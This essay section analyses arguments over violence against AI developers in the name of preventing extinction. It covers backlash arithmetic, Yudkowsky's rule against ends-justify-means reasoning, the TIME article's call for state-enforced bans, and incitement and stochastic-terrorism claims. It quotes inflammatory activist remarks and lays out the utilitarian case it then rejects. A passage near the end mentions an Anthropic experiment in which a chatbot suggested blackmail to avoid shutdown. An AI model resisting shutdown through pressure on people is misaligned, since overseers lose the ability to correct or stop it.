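A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about real or invented protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The estimated effect of violent protest was slightly negative, but the data were consistent with a small loss, a small gain or no effect. After reviewing the wider research, the commenter thought it 80% likely that violent protests don't work but only 40% likely that they backfire.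 Others doubted even these conclusions, since researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. Reading about a protest in a laboratory is also very different from hearing that someone has tried to kill an executive. The evidence favors peaceful protest, but it doesn't establish that violence harms a cause.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that *N* lives are at stake. An act lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, but raises it by *b* through backlash. The expected number of lives saved is

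*N*(*d* − *b*).

If *N* is 8 billion, *d* is 0.1 percentage points and *b* is 0.3 percentage points, the result is 8 billion × −0.002, an expected loss of 16 million lives. Someone who also counts future generations might make *N* a thousand times larger, which raises the expected loss to 16 billion lives. Higher stakes therefore make a harmful act worse, because they enlarge the result without changing its sign.

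The probability of doom doesn't appear in the formula. It only limits *d*, because no act can remove more risk than there is. A person whose estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 90% has learned nothing about whether violence would help. The same is true of someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that raising the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would still be a catastrophe. With 8 billion people, that one percentage point is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

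It also wouldn't be enough for *d* to be larger than *b*, because an act that helps slightly is still a poor choice if the same person could have helped more by peaceful means. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that he didn't clearly distinguish the claim that violence doesn't help at all from the claim that it helps less than the alternatives. Someone tempted by violence may reject the first claim without considering the second.

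This also partly answers Dossier's question about what believers should do if politics fails. The failure of a law doesn't make an attack effective. Another commenter noted that anyone who tried to stop AI by force would eventually have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than winning a vote in Congress.

### What if it did work?

The critics' best answer is that this objection is purely instrumental and would fail if *d* exceeded *b*. If *d* were larger by just one in a billion, the formula would give an expected gain of eight lives, more than the one victim's life. With such large stakes, almost any positive margin would outweigh almost any ordinary harm. Dossier is therefore right about a utilitarian who accepts the second premise without limit and acts on their own estimates. A firm refusal to use violence also requires either a moral rule or a reason for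 people to distrust those estimates.

Mowshowitz writes that violence is ineffective but "would be immoral even if it were effective". He therefore denies the second premise as well as the third, at least for private violence. He says advocates talk so much about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong, and he thinks it absurd to treat anyone who leaves that unsaid as a potential killer. This is a fair defense of their sincerity. But he mostly asserts that effective violence would still be immoral, and someone who thinks saving humanity overrides ordinary morality would want an argument for that claim.

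Yudkowsky had offered a reason in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), which argues that evolution has left people with "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors gained by seizing power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for everyone's benefit, so feeling sure that a crime would serve the common good is poor evidence that it would. He therefore recommends the seemingly paradoxical rule that people who care about their tribe should refuse to murder even when a murder would benefit it. The rule is meant for cases in which breaking it seems right. According to a commenter, when people asked Yudkowsky in 2026 whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he replied that he had not said so and linked to this essay.

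Yudkowsky's rule is not absolute, since he says he doesn't regard such prohibitions as right in themselves and that a mind without human biases could be right to kill one innocent person to save five. For humans, though, the numerical example supports his rule. Nobody can estimate *d* − *b* to within one part in a billion, and on the available evidence even its sign is uncertain. People who acted whenever their own estimate was above zero would sometimes kill because of a small error, and the higher they thought the stakes were, the smaller the error would need to be.

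A critic could reply that people who distrust their judgment about murder should also distrust their judgment about AI doom. Perhaps they should, to some extent. But other people can examine and dispute a published prediction, and the person who made it can withdraw it, while a killing is irreversible.

### The TIME article and the use of state force

One X user whom Mowshowitz quotes had a sharper objection. The user claimed that Yudkowsky had already said it would be moral to use nuclear weapons against other countries to stop superintelligence, so he could object to smaller acts of violence only for being less effective. This misstates what Yudkowsky proposed, but he does accept that states may kill people to prevent extinction.

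Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down large computer clusters, track the sale of AI chips and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the states in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear powers in the agreement should also accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

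Yudkowsky reads the article as calling for lawful force, the kind that backs every law. People who refuse to pay taxes can end up in prison, and police may shoot them if they try to escape. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argues that such force differs from private violence because people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. He writes that Altman should have to fear the state if he breaks a ban on superintelligence, but should have no fear of "fire in the night". States would also have to announce the threat of force in advance, since wars have started when one government misjudged what another would fight over.

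Yudkowsky thinks only a ban enforced everywhere could prevent extinction. States might be able to enforce one, but a man with a firebomb can't. Yudkowsky can therefore consistently accept a version of the second premise for governments and reject private violence, both because it would fail and because people shouldn't trust themselves to decide when to kill.

Some early reports got Yudkowsky's proposal wrong. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that wouldn't stop their research. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if a nuclear-armed country threatened to retaliate, and that he supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He had been less careful in old, unscripted remarks, quoted by a commenter in 2026, in which he imagined the United States and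 China agreeing by treaty to use nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remarks and apologized for them.

On the other reading, the article weakens the taboo on violence, whatever its author intended. John Alioto, an AI engineer, argued in Doom Debates' *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026) that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that "helped create this moment". The host, Liron Shapira, replied that the article had the same structure as any proposal for international law.

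The proposed treaty differs from others because it could lead to airstrikes on countries that never signed it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the proposal an "unprecedented sanctioning of force" and noted that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor. Yudkowsky concedes much of this in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, a forum post that reproduces his 2023 replies. He calls a threat against countries outside the treaty "extraordinary", though he cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

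The distinction between state and private force is also less clear than he suggests. One commenter on his 2026 essay pointed out that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that the king himself was breaking. Another, writing from Russia, described laws so broad that everyone breaks one, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. State force there is unpredictable, and no one can be sure of avoiding it. These examples show that some states use force lawlessly and that some rebels have had some justification, but they don't give a private person in a country with working courts and elections any reason to attack an AI developer.

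## What counts as incitement, and who is to blame?

People who warn of extinction may have done nothing wrong, even if their warnings helped push someone toward violence. Critics who say the warnings "incite" violence could mean any of three things. The first is incitement, a crime with a narrow legal definition. The second is stochastic terrorism, the contested idea that hostile public speech makes violence by some unknown listener more likely, without calling for it. The third is carelessness, a milder moral charge that the speaker could have given the same warning in a less dangerous way. *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (2025) treats incitement and stochastic violence as closely related but notes that only incitement is recognized in law.

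### The legal test

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible revenge against the government. The Court ruled that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Someone who shouts "burn it down" to a crowd with torches outside a building could meet this test, but someone who writes in a book that such buildings ought to burn almost certainly wouldn't, because readers have time to think and other people have time to respond.

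"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional prediction that doesn't propose any action, so it isn't close to incitement.

Stop AI's slogan "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" demands something a government could do lawfully. Stop AI (2025) used a very similar slogan to announce a peaceful protest that July. But the test covers any lawless action, including nonviolent crimes, and Stop AI's members have blocked OpenAI's doors. An organizer who told people standing at the doors with a chain to lock them might well be inciting a crime, though it would be something like trespass.

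In his podcast interview of October 2024, Kirchner also said that he wanted to find "an aggressive prosecutor" to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. The charge would almost certainly fail, since attempted murder requires an intent to kill, but asking for a prosecution is lawful. Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argued over a similar demand. One said that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, and took this as an indirect call for violence by the state. Another answered that wanting courts to punish people who endanger everyone is not a call for violence. The second commenter is right about ordinary trials, but the Nuremberg comparison is more menacing because that tribunal hanged people for offenses that its creators had defined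 after the fact.

Reichstadter's statement of September 2024, that a world taking proportionate precautions would shoot many AI developers, is the worst of the four because it presents killing as reasonable. It still almost certainly falls short of incitement, because he set no time and was not addressing a crowd that was ready to act. Courts can also punish true threats, but he named no target and described what a hypothetical world would do, not what anyone was going to do. In a post on X after the attack on Altman's home, which Goldman reported, Stop AI said that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025. Its press release of July 24 that year still listed them as cofounders, ten months after Reichstadter's statement, so the statement doesn't seem to have been the immediate reason for his removal.

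John Sherman, who hosted the podcast on which Kirchner spoke, came closer to recommending a crime. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he told listeners the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". This probably wasn't incitement either, since podcast listeners are scattered and hear an episode at different times. But when clips of the remark surfaced, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman, whom it had hired a little over two weeks earlier to run its public engagement. Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

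### Stochastic terrorism

Blaming lawful speech for an attack requires a broader idea than incitement, such as stochastic terrorism. Mowshowitz ends his discussion of that idea by quoting an X user called Tenobrus, who dismissed it as an "unfalsifiable" way to tie opponents' speech to acts they had nothing to do with. Tenobrus noted that both parties had made this accusation. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had accused Republicans of stochastic terrorism for criticizing her, and people on the right had accused the left of it over protests against immigration enforcement.

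Tenobrus is right about single attacks. If a listener turns violent, the accuser can count that as confirmation, and if nobody does, the accuser can say that the speech only raised a small chance. The claim that some kind of speech makes violence more common is testable in principle, but people usually accuse one speaker after one attack, when the evidence is weakest. After the 2011 shooting of Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, in which six people died, many people blamed Sarah Palin, whose political action committee had published a map with crosshairs over districts that included Giffords's. In a discussion among readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one reader who was no admirer of Palin called the accusation "ridiculous" and said that the gunman was probably mentally ill.

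The idea also leaves out whether the speech is true. A warning that a dam is about to burst might lead someone to attack the dam's owner, but the people living below it would still need to hear the warning. After the attack on Altman's home, Shoshana Weissmann wrote on X that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such behavior and that it had to stop. Mowshowitz replied that she had given no argument about whether it was true that AI could end humanity. Another X user he quotes said that, on Weissmann's view, either no new technology can ever threaten humanity's existence or nobody may say so when one does.

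One reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a harder case, the Nuremberg Files, a website that published private identifying information about abortion providers. People shared it on message boards where others wrote that killing those providers would be virtuous. A second reader agreed that people accuse others of incitement far too freely, but thought speech like this was clearly intended to get someone hurt.

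The Nuremberg Files were dangerous because they showed potential attackers whom to look for. Context can also make a target clear. When someone on X brought up "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", the question Henry II supposedly asked before his knights killed Thomas Becket, Tenobrus called it straightforward incitement. Henry was talking about one man to people who served him, which is very different from giving a book a frightening title. By this measure, one of the riskier publications of April 2026 was a San Francisco Standard article about a suspected second attack at Altman's house. Mowshowitz quotes a complaint that the article included Altman's address and a picture of the house.

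### A duty to be careful

A weaker standard would let people give frightening warnings but expect them to take care. One reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed that people whose accusations might get someone attacked have "a particular moral duty" to check their facts. The reader's example was a claim that the police murder members of some group with impunity. People need to know if this is true, but a false claim could lead to violence against police officers or discourage victims from reporting crimes. Others objected that people should always check their facts. The reader replied that they should put in more effort when a mistake would do more harm.

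Nobody can check a prediction of extinction the way they would check a report of a shooting, but a speaker can give reasons, say how confident they are, and leave out accusations they can't support. Reichstadter promoted a blockade of OpenAI by claiming, "These people want to see you dead." That accusation was unsupported, because building something dangerous doesn't show that a person wants anyone to die.

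Stronger words attract more attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a YouTube video by Drew Spartz about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The new title was based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, so it was not a lie, but he chose the more frightening word because the milder one had failed.

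Mowshowitz wants advocates to give up some language even if they think it is accurate. He wants them to stop calling people "evil" or "murderers", and above all "mass murderers" or "child murderers". He also wants them to stop saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves", asking what anyone expected, or describing violence as the "inevitable result" of failing to stop the companies. Kirchner's remark about attempted murder breaks the first rule, as does a message in which Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer".

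He defends other language as long as the speaker believes it. People may state their probability of doom, or say "if X, then Y" when they think Y is very likely given X, for example above 90%. They may call the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat, or even call Anthropic's Mythos model or a similarly advanced AI a "weapon of mass destruction". He accepts "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it is about cause and effect, but not "anyone who is trying to build it is a mass murderer", because that assigns moral blame.

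A listener can get from the first sentence to the second fairly quickly, but only with an extra premise. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that it matters whether the people building AI know their work is bad. Many of them think the danger is small or that they can control it, and calling them murderers ignores that question. So the line is sensible, though Mowshowitz doesn't always draw it in the right place. Keeping the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" is strange, for example, because the United States used it to justify invading Iraq.

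### Criticism from industry and the White House

Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote after the attack that the rhetoric of the "pause/stop crowd" was "out of control" and getting worse. He added that it had always had the potential to cause violence and that this no longer seemed hypothetical, according to AFP's *‘Existential risk’* (2026). Mowshowitz partly agrees, complaining that some activists scream abuse at people who disagree with them, including Ball and himself, and accuse those people of trying to please the AI companies.

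Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had a broader complaint. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), adding that expressing such "thoughts and ideas" has consequences. NonZero Newsletter reports that he linked the attack to "the Doomers", whose view of humanity he called "very, very negative and dark". Advocates could meet Ball's objection by changing their tone, but they probably could not satisfy Lehane without giving up the prediction itself, which would benefit his employer.

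On April 12, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Mowshowitz read this as a call to stop saying that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and thought it especially unacceptable from a senior official. Incitement is a crime, and Krishnan applied the word to people whose book title is plainly lawful speech. Coming from the White House, that could make a cautious publisher or donor wonder whether the government might act on the accusation. But Krishnan threatened nobody with a penalty, so calling his post censorship would go too far.

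Weiss-Blatt asked Goldman more directly how long "the people fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility for radicalization. Mowshowitz answers that nobody is responsible for everyone who posts on their public server or repeats their slogans, but he also thinks that people who hear their own rhetoric from someone violent should reexamine it. Both points are compatible if blame depends on what harm a speaker could foresee and how easily they could have avoided it. Reichstadter could have given the same warning of extinction without mentioning bullets, but Soares and Yudkowsky can't leave out the deaths without changing what they are warning about. After the OpenAI lockdown in November 2025, every advocate also had more reason to expect that a frightened listener might turn violent.

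### What the activists changed

Before the attacks, PauseAI and Stop AI had both said that they did not allow "even joking about violence", according to Weiss-Blatt's essay in Techdirt. In its statement after the lockdown, PauseAI US said that it vetted signs and banned exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as a threat. Such rules govern what people say at a protest or on a forum, but do much less to limit what they post under their own names.

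After Kirchner disappeared, Sherman publicly begged him not to do anything violent and deleted the podcast episode with him, "Go to Jail to Stop AI". Sherman's documentary with Stop AI, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, was also removed from YouTube after about 60,000 views. Weiss-Blatt had kept copies of both. The removals meant that fewer new listeners would hear Kirchner say that a criminal record didn't matter, but they also made it harder for outsiders to check what the activists had been saying before anyone was worried about him.

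After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI said that its members were "not so-called doomers", because they believed a pause was entirely achievable, and that it rejected personal attacks as unethical as well as bad tactics. This hopeful message addresses one of the critics' main worries, since someone who thinks peaceful politics can still work has less reason to despair. But Mowshowitz disliked PauseAI's claim that its movement was the peaceful path and that the world needed it to avoid situations like this one. He thought such talk risked inflaming things further for little gain.

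PauseAI also cut ties with PauseAI US, partly over personal attacks. It argued that attacking people's character conflicts with a commitment to nonviolence. Several LessWrong commenters thought this confused criticism with violence. One argued that people have to be able to say that an executive breaks promises, because judging character is part of how a society gets people to behave well. Another suggested that organizations should stick to what they can verify, such as a company going back on an earlier commitment, and leave individuals to say whom they distrust. That would avoid many reckless accusations without protecting powerful people from scrutiny.

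### Warnings and threats from the other side

AI executives have issued warnings much like those they now want activists to tone down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Such warnings have continued since the attack. In September 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei argued that AI development was advancing at an unsafe pace.

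Hours after the firebombing, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He later wrote of his remark about a press article, "That was a bad word choice and i wish i hadn't used it," according to The Verge. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that the industry's warnings were as much a sales tactic as a sincere prediction, and that the executives who made them were now telling everyone to calm down.

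Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* criticizes OpenAI on more practical grounds. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees with Altman that people who can control AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence. But OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill, lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. If having lawful ways to act on their fears makes people less likely to commit attacks, a company that fights regulation is limiting those lawful options.

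This doesn't excuse activists who call people murderers, since the executives' warnings were forecasts and didn't accuse anyone of wanting to kill. But it is inconsistent to treat the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as incitement and the 2023 statement as responsible leadership, because both are public warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The book states this with far more certainty, but that doesn't make it a call to violence.

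Critics of the AI companies have also reported threats. The prominent critic Gary Marcus wrote that an investor had called for violence against him. Mowshowitz says that some accelerationists have threatened opponents of AI, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. This repeats the argument from high stakes, including the use of "murderer" for opponents.

The most explicit suggestion of a crime among the posts Mowshowitz collected came from an X user mocking Elmore, an activist. The user asked why she didn't bomb a data center if stopping AI was so important, and told her to "go make it happen". The user was presumably trying to expose her as insincere, so this wasn't incitement under *Brandenburg*. But the post named both a weapon and a target, and a frightened stranger could have read it too.
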